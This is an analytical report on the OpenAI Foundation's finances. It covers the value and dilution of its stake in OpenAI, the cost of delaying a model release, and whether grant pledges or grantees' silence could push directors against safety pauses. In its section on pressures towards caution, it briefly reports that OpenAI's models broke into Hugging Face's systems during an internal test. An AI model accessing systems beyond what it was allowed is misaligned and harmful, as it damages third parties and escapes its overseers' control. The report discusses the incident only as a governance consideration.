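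A tenfold rise in 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. The $26.8 billion in the tax filing is therefore an estimate of what the warrant is worth today, given that its payoff in 2040 is uncertain. That estimate makes up 16% of the Foundation's reported holdings. The Foundation could get money from the warrant earlier only if it found a buyer or lender, assuming the contract allows that. A delay in 2026 would affect the payoff only if it changed the share price in 2040.

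### Dilution since October 2025

When a company issues new shares, each existing owner's percentage falls. If the $852 billion valuation in the March 2026 round included the $122 billion of new money, as such figures usually do, the new investors bought 14.3% of the company. The Foundation's 26% would have fallen to about 22.3%, worth about $190 billion. Two public estimates from 2026 are close to that. *Is OpenAI's new foundation a $180 billion distraction?* puts the stake at about $180 billion, and Not For Private Gain's September update puts it at nearly $200 billion. Shares issued to employees or for acquisitions would have reduced the percentage further. The August buyback would have raised it by about 0.2 percentage points if OpenAI cancelled the shares it bought.

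The Foundation's percentage fell, but its stake still gained about $60 billion because the new investors paid a higher price per share. On these figures, the share price rose by about 46% and the company's valuation rose by 70%. The valuation rose more mostly because it includes the cash that the new investors put in. This difference also affects the warrant, because OpenAI's fuller explanation ties the trigger to the share price, although Taylor described it as a "valuation milestone". With the number of shares that existed after the March round, a tenfold increase in the share price would imply a company worth about $5.8 trillion, compared with $5 trillion with the number that existed at the recapitalization.

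Raising money at a low share price does more lasting harm. If investors had put in the same $122 billion at half the share price, they would have bought about 25% of the company and left the Foundation with about 19.5%. The Foundation would still own that smaller percentage if the price later recovered. A delay could therefore permanently reduce the Foundation's stake if it forced OpenAI to sell new shares while the price was down. A delay while the company had plenty of cash would not have this effect.

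The headline valuation may also overstate what the Foundation's shares are worth. OpenAI may issue up to 23.4 billion shares, including 5.5 billion preferred shares, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Owners of preferred shares usually get their money back first if a company fails or is sold at a low price. If the March investors received such shares, an ordinary share would be worth somewhat less than theirs. The gap appears small, because OpenAI paid its staff based on the March valuation in the August tender.

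### Whether selling shares would weaken control

The Foundation's power to appoint the company's directors comes from a separate class of stock, Class N. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the Foundation keeps control for as long as it holds Class N shares, and only its own board can decide to give them up. The shares also give it a veto over changes to the company's stated mission, a sale of the company, and most new shares with a vote on directors. The Foundation could sell all its ordinary shares and keep these powers.

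Selling shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove directors against the Foundation's wishes. Not For Private Gain's *November update* notes that the Foundation shares the power to remove directors with other shareholders. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation owns 22.3%, nearly 86% of the remaining shares would have to support a removal to reach the required two-thirds. If the Foundation sold $25 billion of shares at the August price, its stake would fall to about 19.4% and the support needed from the remaining shares to about 83%. Without any ordinary shares, it could not block a two-thirds majority. Even then, the yearly limit on removals would still apply, and the Foundation would choose the replacements.

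The Foundation can therefore keep control without keeping its whole stake. Selling some shares early would also reduce the conflict between grants and caution, because the Foundation could then pay for its pledges whatever happened to the share price. However, it would give up any later gains on the shares it sold. A director who expected rapid growth might prefer to wait, which would leave the grants dependent on the share price for longer.

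### No minimum payout

The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity despite its name, so the 5% annual payout rule for private foundations does not apply to it. The law professor Aprill, in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, explains why it still qualified as one after the recapitalization. The nonprofit filed its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* on the form for charities other than private foundations.

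If the tax authorities reclassified the Foundation as a private foundation, it would have to raise far more cash. Private foundations generally must pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. At the August valuation, 5% of the Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth about $9.5 billion, more than OpenAI's largest tender offer. A private foundation also generally cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, including its insiders' shares, so the Foundation would probably have to sell part of its stake.

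How the Foundation raises money could affect its status as a public charity. Many public charities qualify by showing that enough of their support comes from the public. Under this test, dividends and very large gifts from a single donor count mostly or entirely as non-public support, while profits from selling investments are left out of the calculation. If the Foundation relies on this test, selling shares would be safer than taking a large dividend or a large gift from the company.

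As long as it remains a public charity, the OpenAI Foundation does not have to sell shares after their price falls. It could keep them and slow new grants until the price recovered. A private foundation with the same holdings would still owe its annual payout and might have to sell at the low price.

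## What a delay would cost the Foundation, in numbers

A delay would cost the Foundation money by lowering the value of its shares. The loss would be the Foundation's percentage of the company multiplied by the fall in the company's value. If it owned 20% of a company whose value fell by $100 billion, it would lose $20 billion on paper. Both numbers are uncertain for OpenAI, because the Foundation's percentage has changed since the recapitalization and the fall depends on how investors would react. The results below are therefore rough estimates, not forecasts.

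### The percentage and the price

OpenAI (2026) described the $852 billion valuation in its March funding round as "post money", so it includes the $122 billion that investors put in. As long as the round diluted every owner in proportion, this supports the earlier estimate that the Foundation owns about 22.3% of OpenAI, a stake worth $190 billion. A 10% fall in OpenAI's value would then reduce the value of that stake by $19 billion.

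Microsoft's stake is a check on the 22.3%, because Microsoft publishes its percentage and the Foundation does not. Microsoft still held about 27% on 31 March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026). Its stake was 25% in June and 24% in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). If the Foundation's stake shrank in the same proportion, it now owns about 23%.

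Part of the difference may come from Amazon. It agreed to invest $50 billion in the March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*. If Amazon has not yet received the shares for that $35 billion, the same arithmetic gives 24.1% for Microsoft and 23.2% for the Foundation. However, Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026) lists Microsoft among the investors in the round. If Microsoft bought new shares, its percentage fell less than the Foundation's.

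A leaked shareholder table that has circulated since April lists the Foundation's stake as 25.8%, according to the website Circlo. It also lists Microsoft's at about $228 billion, or nearly 27% of $852 billion, which is higher than Microsoft's own later figures. The table may therefore date from before the March investors received their shares. The calculations here use 22.3% for the Foundation. At 23%, every loss would be about 3% larger.

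OpenAI's valuation has changed more than the Foundation's percentage stake. In November 2026 OpenAI raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, which cites CNBC. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) cautioned that OpenAI had not confirmed the valuation and that it might not be measured the same way as the $852 billion one. If the two are comparable, the Foundation's shares are now worth about $275 billion, and the dollar losses below would be about 1.45 times as large.

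### Pricing a pure delay

In the simplest case, OpenAI earns the same profits, but each arrives later by the length of the delay. Investors pay less for a later profit because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait. If they want 10% a year, $110 in a year's time is worth $100 today. A one-year delay would therefore reduce the company's value by a proportion of 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. For a delay of T years and a required annual return of r, the proportion lost is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T.

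The 10% rate is an assumption. It is close to the long-run average return on American shares, but investors in young, loss-making companies often want a higher return. The table shows the loss to the Foundation at three rates, starting from shares worth $190 billion. The last column assumes that OpenAI also permanently loses a tenth of its value to rivals.

| Length of delay | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year | 10% a year, plus a tenth of value lost to rivals |
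|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $0.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $19.6 billion |
| Three months | $2.3 billion | $4.5 billion | $8.5 billion | $23.0 billion |
| One year | $9.0 billion | $17.3 billion | $31.6 billion | $34.5 billion |

At 10%, a two-week delay costs about 0.4% of the stake. That is small next to the 47% rise in OpenAI's valuation between March and November, a period in which the company paused some of its training. A year's delay costs $17 billion. At the November valuation it costs about $25 billion, which happens to equal the whole pledge.

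### Rivals, existing products and continuing losses

A short delay would hurt the Foundation mainly if OpenAI permanently lost ground to its rivals. A two-week delay is unlikely to cost OpenAI a tenth of its value, but a permanent loss of even 1% of that value would raise the Foundation's loss from $0.7 billion to $2.6 billion. Customers may move to another company's model if it is better and already on sale, and some will not come back. If rivals slow down as well, most of this loss disappears. A director who fears the losses in the last column of the table therefore has a reason to want an industry-wide pause.

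The pure delay also assumes that OpenAI's income stops moving forward, but a safety-motivated delay usually holds back one model while the company keeps selling the others. OpenAI had about $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 50% more than in the second, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. If the delayed model accounted for half of the company's future value, the delay would cost half the figure in the table.

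Continuing losses, however, would raise the cost of a delay. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the same quarter was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of pay in shares. The company has also said it is committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on data centres and other infrastructure in the coming years, and suppliers will want much of that money whether or not a model is ready. If a year's delay added a full year of losses at the third-quarter rate before the profits arrived, the extra losses would come to about $44 billion, and the Foundation's share to nearly $10 billion. Together with the $17 billion for lost time, the delay would cost the Foundation about $27 billion, or 14% of its stake. A two-week delay would cost it about $1.1 billion.

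A long delay could also hold up money that OpenAI is counting on. If the delay postponed a stock-market listing, Amazon could withhold its $35 billion, enough to cover about nine months of losses at the recent rate. OpenAI might then have to sell new shares sooner and at a low price, which would permanently dilute the Foundation's stake.

Investors can also value the company lower for reasons unrelated to safety. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion in its latest round, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. It cut its target to between $15 billion and $20 billion after reassessing investors' appetite, as concern grew about the cost of AI infrastructure. The Foundation's 22% share of the $150 billion gap between $1.4 trillion and $1.25 trillion is about $33 billion, more than a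 year's pure delay would cost at either valuation. The Foundation did not lose that money, because no investor had paid the higher price, but the gap gives an idea of how uncertain the value of its stake ordinarily is. EconoTimes reported that annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, unchanged from two months earlier, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. Weak sales and OpenAI's own pauses may each have affected the price, and outsiders cannot separate their effects.

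### Set against the $25 billion

The Foundation's reported holdings of $167 billion at the end of 2025 were 6.7 times the $25 billion pledge, so they would have had to fall by about 85% before they no longer covered it. That total includes the warrant, which would be almost worthless after such a fall, so the ordinary shares alone are a fairer measure. They are worth 7.6 times the pledge at the March price and about 11 times at the November price.

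For the ordinary shares to be worth less than $25 billion, OpenAI's valuation would have to fall below about $112 billion, which is less than the $157 billion at which its staff sold shares in November 2024. A pure delay, discounted at 10% a year from the March valuation, would have to last about 21 years to reduce their value to $25 billion, or about 11 years at 20%. Losing most of the market to rivals could reduce it that far much faster, but that fall would have more to do with OpenAI's competitive position than with any one decision to wait.

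The stake is therefore large enough that a pause would not force the Foundation to break its $25 billion promise. A director could still argue that a pause would reduce the total the Foundation can give, or delay some of its grants. A $17 billion loss equals 17 years of grants at the current target of $1 billion a year.

But at that rate the Foundation would spend only about 0.5% of its stake a year, while a 10% annual return would add $19 billion. Unless it speeds up, it would not have spent the money lost to a delay for decades. A delay would matter more to the grants if the Foundation spent faster. If it paid out the $9.5 billion a year expected of a private foundation its size, a 9% fall in the value of its stake would cut that by nearly $0.9 billion.

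### When there are no buyers for the shares

The coverage figures are based on the Foundation selling its shares at close to the reported price. It might have to accept much less if it sold in a hurry. Even if buyers paid only half the reported price, OpenAI's valuation would have to fall by about 74% from its March level before the shares stopped covering the pledge, so a discount alone does not support the claim that a delay would break the promise.

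The timing of the grants is more vulnerable than their total. To raise $1 billion, the Foundation would have to sell 0.53% of its shares at the March price and 0.59% after a 10% fall, a difference that hardly matters. But if a delay frightened buyers away or postponed a tender offer or a listing, the Foundation could raise nothing, however valuable its shares were on paper. If it planned to sell $5 billion of shares a year for five years and found no buyers in one of them, it would finish paying the pledge a year late. Recipients would get the same total, but they would have to wait, and a research team without other funding might break up in the meantime.

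The November round suggests that this could happen even without a safety delay. OpenAI raised half of what it first wanted and postponed its listing. If the Foundation had tried to sell $5 billion of shares to the same investors, it would have competed with the company for money that was already scarce.

The Foundation may have had an earlier chance to avoid the problem. In February 2026 The Information reported that the Foundation could sell several billion dollars' worth of shares to financial investors during the March round to limit dilution, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). It is not public whether the sale went ahead. If the Foundation sold $3 billion of shares, it has enough cash for three years of grants at its current target, and a delay during those years would not affect them.

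The argument against a delay is also weaker if the Foundation cannot sell shares this year, because a fall in their price would not reduce this year's grants. The grants would then depend on cash or on help from OpenAI, which is losing billions of dollars a quarter. A delay could still hurt the grants by making OpenAI less able to help, but a reserve would protect them. Selling 1% of the stake at the March price would raise $1.9 billion, enough for nearly two years of grants at the present rate.

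### The warrant's added sensitivity

The warrant is more sensitive to a delay than ordinary shares because it has a fixed end date. An ordinary share can reach a given price a year late and still be worth that price, but the warrant pays nothing if the share price passes its tenfold threshold only after October 2040. To reach the threshold in time, the price must grow 16.6% a year for 15 years. If it doesn't grow at all in one of those years, it must grow 17.9% in each of the other 14.

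A small difference in the final share price can greatly change the warrant's payoff, which depends only on how far the price finishes above the threshold. If the share price grows by 20% a year for 15 years, it ends at 15.4 times its starting level. Losing a year of growth reduces that to 12.8 times, which would make ordinary shares worth 17% less. Under the common design described earlier, the warrant would lose nearly half its value, because the excess over the threshold would fall from 5.4 times the starting price to 2.8. With growth of 17% a year, the price would finish just above the threshold after 15 years, but losing a year would leave it below the threshold and the warrant would pay nothing.

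If the March and November valuations are comparable, the share price has already roughly doubled since the recapitalization, so it now needs to grow by only about 11.8% a year to reach the threshold in time, or 12.7% if it loses another year. A two-week delay in 2026 would hardly change the price in 2040 unless it caused a lasting loss of customers. The warrant is probably worth more now than the $26.8 billion in the tax filing. A director who gave the warrant a lot of weight would have more reason to resist long delays, which is the pressure Not For Private Gain warned about.

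### The delay that pays for itself

All of these loss estimates hold only if OpenAI would have been safe without the delay. If releasing a dangerous model could destroy the company, the Foundation's shares are at risk either way, and a delay works like insurance. The Foundation gives up a small, fairly certain part of its wealth to reduce the chance of losing all of it.

Suppose that releasing a model now carries a 9.1% risk of a disaster that would make the shares worthless, and that a year of further safety work would remove the risk. Without the delay, the Foundation has a 90.9% chance of keeping $190 billion, worth about $172.5 billion on average. With the delay, it is certain to keep shares worth $172.5 billion, so the two options are about equal. If the risk is higher than that, the Foundation is better off waiting, even if its directors care only about the money.

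The same holds when the delay only reduces the risk. If the risk were 20%, a year's delay would pay for itself by cutting it to 12%, a drop of 8 percentage points. Short delays would need a much smaller reduction. The table gives the smallest risk that would justify each delay, assuming the delay removes it completely. The last column also includes harm to other people, assuming the disaster would cost them $1 trillion, a little under 1% of the world's annual output.

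| Delay, priced at 10% a year | Cost to the Foundation | Risk that justifies it, counting only the stake | Risk that justifies it, counting $1 trillion of harm to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | $0.7 billion | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| Three months | $4.5 billion | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| One year | $17.3 billion | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| One year, with a tenth of value lost to rivals | $34.5 billion | 18.2% | 2.9% |

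This calculation favours delay in some ways. It assumes that a disaster would wipe out the Foundation's whole stake, but few accidents would destroy the company. If a disaster took only 30% of the stake, a delay would have to remove about three times as much risk to pay for itself financially, or 30 percentage points for a year and 1.2 for two weeks. The calculation also leaves out the disadvantages for people outside the Foundation, such as customers who wait longer for a useful product. Most importantly, the safety benefit of a delay depends on what OpenAI's researchers do with the time, and it could be small if a rival released an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

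In another way the calculation understates the case for caution. It treats every dollar as equally valuable to the Foundation, but the first $25 billion pays for the pledge and the last $25 billion has no planned use. A delay would reduce the money that has no planned use, while a disaster that wiped out the shares would also take the money for the pledge. So a director who mainly wanted to keep the promise to patients should accept a costly delay for a smaller reduction in risk than the table requires.

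### From dollars to lives

A director could make the loss sound much worse by expressing it in deaths, because the Foundation's largest promise is partly about curing diseases. Converting the $17 billion cost of a year's delay into deaths requires assuming how much it costs to save a life. At $10,000 a life, the delay would mean about 1.7 million deaths, and at $10 million, about 1,700. Nobody knows the cost per life saved for research of this kind.

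Converting the lost money into lost lives also assumes that the Foundation would have spent it on health, although it funds AI resilience, jobs and community groups too. It assumes that the research would have succeeded, although Alzheimer's drugs have a poor record, and that other funders would not have filled the gap. A cure would also have to reach patients who would otherwise have died, and each year between the grant and the cure makes the estimate less certain. If the Foundation could pay for the same research from the rest of its wealth, the delay would not cause any of these deaths.

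The number of patients helped is easiest to estimate for the hepatitis C project, but that project is also among the grants a delay would threaten least. Its $100 million is about 0.05% of the Foundation's stake at the March price, so the Foundation could pay for it after almost any fall in the share price, as long as it had some cash. A fall would threaten the grants the Foundation might make decades from now. Nobody has chosen the diseases or researchers for those grants, so there is no sound basis for estimating how many people they would save.

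## How public promises could press on directors

A pause would not force the Foundation to break its $25 billion promise, because its shares are worth several times that sum. Any pressure the promise put on directors would have to come from people. Critics might blame directors for late grants, recipients might press for their money, and the Foundation's staff might defend their programmes. Groups that would otherwise call for caution might also keep quiet in the hope of a grant, which would make a risky release easier for the board. Only this last possibility has much research behind it, and the research concerns other companies.

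### Reputation

Taylor announced the largest promises under his own name, so reporters would ask him to explain if grants arrived late. Other directors would have less to explain. Vélez, Vince and Christiano joined the Foundation's board months after the $25 billion pledge, and Kolter, whose committee can stop a release, did not announce the pledge.

Critics can embarrass a director in the press and among other philanthropists, but they cannot vote one out. There is little evidence that embarrassment makes powerful people keep promises to give.

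The closest comparison is the Giving Pledge, which Warren Buffett and Bill and Melinda Gates started in 2010 to persuade very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Altman signed it in 2024. Signatories publish a letter and attend yearly meetings, but nobody checks whether they pay, according to Kommersant's *Миллиардер, не филантроп, плейбой*, a December 2026 article. Buffett called it a moral promise. Larry Ellison, a co-founder of Oracle and one of the first to sign, has withdrawn and redirected the money to his own research organisation. The name of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, disappeared from the list in 2024, and he later said that charity does the world more harm than good.

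These cases show that prominent people can abandon a public promise and even defend doing so, but not how many signatories have kept theirs. The comparison is also imperfect, because a signatory gives up a personal fortune, while the Foundation's directors give away money that already belongs to a charity. The directors may be readier to keep their promise because they can do so without spending their own money.

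The Foundation appears to have met its one dated target early and has moved much more slowly on its undated $25 billion pledge, which suggests that setting a date for a pledge helps. However, a lack of staff in its first months may better explain the slow pace.

Even a director determined to meet the $1 billion target would have little reason to oppose delaying a model, because $1 billion is only about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake. Reputation would matter more if the board had promised a much larger sum by a fixed date, or if it had no cash and could not sell shares. Most people would also forgive a late grant more readily if it was late because OpenAI had held back a dangerous model.

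It is well documented that directors made these promises publicly and have kept those with deadlines so far. Any claim that fear of breaking a promise has influenced a decision about a model is conjecture.

### Recipients

Recipients can ask directors for the money, tell reporters what losing it would mean, or sue if they have a signed agreement. How hard they push depends on how much of their work the money supports.

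The community groups have the least reason to expect more grants. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the second People-First round gave 163 groups an average of about $307,000, and most of them were new to the fund. Most of the 208 groups in the first round therefore got nothing in the second, even though the Foundation's shares had risen since. These groups would find it hard to blame a safety delay for missing out.

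Newsrooms have similar reasons not to rely on the money. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, estimates that OpenAI has given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, through the People-First fund and two journalism charities. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, and both charities are occasional clients of his. He warns newsrooms to assume the money will stop, as Facebook's did when the company lost interest in funding news.

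The medical recipients have more to lose. The planned Alzheimer's grants average over $16 million per institution. A laboratory that used such a grant to hire researchers for several years would suffer if an instalment came late. The Common Health Coalition could point to hepatitis C patients who would go untreated. A director would find that appeal harder to dismiss than one from an investor.

But a recipient could object to a delay only if it learned of the delay in time, and even the dates of the SSC's two formal requests for a delay are still not public. When the board discusses a release in private, patients can influence the discussion only if directors think of them unprompted, which outsiders cannot observe. There is no public report that a recipient has asked the Foundation to avoid a delay.

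### Staff and budget

Besides its programme heads, the Foundation hired a chief financial officer, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold, in 2026, according to Observer. It plans to run some of its economic programmes itself as well as make grants, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Foundation commits $250 million to help workers, economies navigate AI disruption*. This makes its budget harder to cut, because a charity can award fewer grants the next year but must keep paying the employees who run its programmes.

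Programme heads can press on directors by proposing budgets, describing the work a cut would end, or resigning in public. Directors may also feel responsible for people they recruited with a promise of large sums. Such pressure is common in organisations, but there is no evidence that it has affected a safety decision at OpenAI.

The Foundation's staff are unlikely to have reason to worry about a delay, because employing them would take so little of its wealth. If the Foundation employed 100 people at an average cost of $400,000, it would spend $40 million a year on them, about 0.02% of the value of its stake in OpenAI. A delay would give them reason to worry only if they expected the budget to grow very quickly, or if the Foundation ran short of cash.

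The Foundation's staff would not necessarily oppose a delay either. Zaremba's programme exists because advanced AI carries risks. Trefethen came from Coefficient Giving, which WTOP News describes as a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that has sometimes clashed with OpenAI over AI. But Zaremba and Makanju came from OpenAI, and if either still owns shares in it, a delay could cost them money whatever happened to the Foundation's budget.

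### Silence

Grants could also weaken outside pressure for caution. A nonprofit that depends on the Foundation's money, or hopes to receive some, might decide not to criticise a release. Directors would then hear fewer objections, and might mistake the silence for agreement.

Economists have studied how corporate giving affects what nonprofits say in public. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, examined the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to American federal agencies about proposed rules between 2003 and 2016. They matched these with grants from foundations linked to large companies, and found three patterns:

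- A nonprofit that had received a grant from a company's foundation in the previous year was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. The calculation allows for the fact that some pairs of companies and nonprofits are always both active on the same issues.
- The nonprofit's comment also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did, especially in the year after a grant. The likeness did not come from the two sides using similar words to disagree.
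- When a recent grantee had commented, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment.

About 10% of an average company's comments had a matching comment from a nonprofit that its foundation had recently supported.

The cause of this pattern is less clear. Some nonprofits may change their position for money. Or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them, just when a rule they both care about comes up. Bertrand and colleagues argue that such gifts can also mislead regulators, who may not know who paid for the comment. They doubt that companies could time their gifts that precisely, but their data do not rule it out.

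In one of their examples, the Coca-Cola Foundation gave $1 million, with no conditions, to an association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to call the evidence "unclear". In another, a judge who struck down New York City's limit on large sugary drinks cited arguments from two nonprofits that had taken money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Christopher Marquis, a management scholar, called the practice "pernicious" in an article by Schoenberger for the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, because regulators probably think such nonprofits are impartial.

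Most of the same economists had already studied whether companies use charity to court politicians. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) examined grants that 324 corporate foundations made between 1998 and 2014. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with issues a company lobbied on, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. The company's political action committee, which donates to election campaigns, gave the member more too. Both kinds of giving fell for a time when members left Congress. A nonprofit with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to receive a corporate grant as a similar nonprofit without one.

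Bertrand and colleagues used the two kinds of giving to estimate how much corporate charity is political. When a company's interest in a politician rose by 10%, its campaign donations rose by about 6.4% and its charitable giving by about 0.4%. They assumed that all campaign donations are political, and that political charity responds to a politician's importance as strongly as campaign donations do. The political share of charity is then 0.4 divided by 6.4, or about 6.3%. That share of all American corporate charitable giving in 2014 came to $1.13 billion, about two and a half times what companies' political action committees gave. The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If a committee seat raised the value of campaign donations twice as much as it raised the value of charity, the political share would double to 12.6%. The study also could not measure what the companies got in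 return.

### How far the research applies to OpenAI

Both studies are about companies that control their foundations, whereas at OpenAI the charity controls the company, at least on paper. Most of the same people sit on both boards, so whether the findings apply to OpenAI depends partly on who really makes the decisions. Aguilar told CalMatters, in *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, that the nonprofit still operates under the influence of the company it is supposed to oversee. If he is right, the Foundation may behave much like an ordinary corporate foundation. The comparison is weaker if the board really puts the Mission first.

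The studies also measure influence on regulators and politicians, and they do not directly test whether a charity's promises change its own directors' decisions. They count comments, so they do not capture groups that stay silent. The SSC has no known process for taking public comments before a release, so any effect of silence would reach directors indirectly, through the press, legislators or the attorneys general.

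The Foundation looks less worrying than the companies in the 2021 study in one respect, which is how openly it gives. Regulators there often did not know about the grants, and a Monsanto executive wrote of "keeping Monsanto in the background" when the company paid advocates to defend a weedkiller. The Foundation shares OpenAI's name and publishes lists of its People-First grantees. But some money reaches newsrooms through other organisations. Tofel says a newsroom that builds AI tools with such money should tell its readers which AI company ultimately paid, not just name the intermediary.

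The timing of the first People-First round gave applicants a reason to be careful about objecting to the restructuring. The nonprofit opened the fund while the attorneys general were still reviewing the restructuring and announced the awards after they had let it go ahead, so some applicants were probably waiting for an answer during the weeks when their objections could have mattered most. There is no evidence that OpenAI planned this, or that any applicant held back because of it.

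At least one grant recipient, PICO California, stayed in Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organisations that had opposed the restructuring. PICO, a network of faith and community groups, received $450,000, more than twice the average grant in that round. Its director told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grant limited its advocacy no more than the ordinary rules for charities do, and the group said it would keep pressing the Foundation to give more. A critic that wants both larger grants and stronger safety controls might have to choose between them if a delay made grants scarcer.

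Newsrooms are a harder case because their reporting is one way the public learns about unsafe releases. Tofel trusts editors to stay independent, but he writes that larger gifts increase "the temptation not to bite the hand offering it". He thinks Google cut its support for news partly because publishers were not grateful enough and support for regulating the company was growing. If he is right, recipients have reason to fear that criticism will cost them money, but one former executive's reading of Google's motives is weak evidence.

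During its lawsuit with Musk, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to several nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring, seeking information about their funding and any ties to Musk. The San Francisco Foundation, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, received one. Advocates told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they saw the subpoenas as intimidation. Robert Ross, who had served on OpenAI's own nonprofit commission, called them "distressing". The prospect of a grant and the fear of a legal bill could both discourage criticism, so if critics did fall silent, the grants might not be the reason.

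A study of the Foundation itself could be much more informative. The Foundation turned down more than nine in ten applicants in the first round, so a researcher with the list of applicants could compare what winners and losers said about OpenAI before and after the awards. If only the winners became less critical, that would be good evidence that the grants discourage criticism. So far, there is solid evidence that corporate grants and friendly comments go together elsewhere, but only conjecture about OpenAI.

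### What critics say, and how the Foundation answers

Nonprofit leaders have complained about the size of the grants and the Foundation's independence. Don Howard, who leads the James Irvine Foundation in California, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the first People-First grants were "an embarrassingly small amount of money". Catherine Bracy, founder of the advocacy group TechEquity, called the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program", whatever it spends. These criticisms could push the board in opposite directions. Larger grants would address Howard's complaint but not Bracy's, and if the Foundation sold its OpenAI shares only as bills came due, they would make it more dependent on the value of those shares.

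Most criticism of the Foundation's independence concerns its ties to the company. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said the two were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The Eyes on OpenAI coalition had wanted the attorneys general to move the charity's assets into a separate, independent nonprofit, and in January 2026 it said it would press the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI companies lost value. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, told CalMatters that the SSC should be more independent, and that a body free of "any pull toward profits" would protect the Mission better.

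OpenAI's nonprofit commission had raised a similar concern. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, it asked for more transparency and a clearer separation between the charity's mission and the company's commercial interests. Ross said there was an "epic struggle between mission and profit" inside OpenAI. The commission disbanded after its report, so it cannot check whether the Foundation followed its advice.

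The Foundation and the company have answered some of these concerns. OpenAI presents the link between its success and the Foundation's giving as a strength, and the product-agnostic terms of the People-First grants counter the charge that the grants are marketing. Neither answer covers what the board would do if caution reduced the money for grants. OpenAI did not respond when CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, or when The Chronicle of Philanthropy asked what it expected to give each year.

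### Pressures towards caution

Some recipients may want OpenAI to slow down, especially the independent testers the resilience programme plans to fund. A longer delay gives them more time to test, and their reputations depend on finding problems before the public does. Their silence would also do the most harm, because directors would take their warnings about a particular model more seriously than a community group's. As of June 2026 the Foundation had not named them, so nobody could compare their public statements before and after the grants.

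An accident would also hurt the Foundation's reputation more than a late grant would. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test. David Krueger, who founded an advocacy group that opposes the race to build more powerful AI, said he would celebrate "when they stop putting my life at risk", according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The Foundation's directors would face such criticism if a released model caused serious harm, because the SSC could have stopped the release, but not if a laboratory's grant arrived a year late.

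The Hugging Face break-in is only a partial guide, because it happened during testing and a later release date would not have prevented it. It also seems to have done OpenAI little financial harm, since investors reportedly valued the company much more highly in November than in March. Directors who fear an accident may therefore be more concerned about their own reputations than about the share price.

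OpenAI has also made public promises that favor caution. Its October 2026 policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, lists "pacing the frontier" as one of three aims, meaning collective action among AI companies, together with government measures, so that safety keeps up with what models can do. The company had not yet published concrete proposals for this. If public promises press on directors at all, this one gives them a reason to accept a delay, especially one that rivals share. Christiano has gone further by putting his own estimate of the danger in writing when he joined the board, so he would find it awkward to defend a risky release by pointing to grants.

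The OpenAI Foundation has set no dates for the $25 billion, so the board could postpone grants after a fall in the share price and outsiders could not point to a missed deadline. This considerably weakens the reputational pressure.

A timetable would help the public hold the board to the pledge, but it would also make any shortfall after a delay more visible. Critics who want larger and more predictable grants could therefore unintentionally add to the pressure against delays. The board could avoid this by selling enough shares to cover the next few years' grants before announcing the dates.

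## Other foundations that depend on one company's shares

Several large charities each depend on the shares of one company they control. Two of them, the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark and the Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania, have faced crises in which their finances conflicted with other interests. Neither had to decide whether to hold back a dangerous product, so their histories are mainly evidence of how a controlling charity behaves when its wealth is at stake.

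### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, which makes insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, through an investment company, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings has about 28% of the shares but about 77% of the votes, because its unlisted shares carry ten times as many votes as those on the stock exchange. Under its articles, the Foundation cannot sell the unlisted shares. Its purposes include giving its companies a stable basis and paying for science and humanitarian work.

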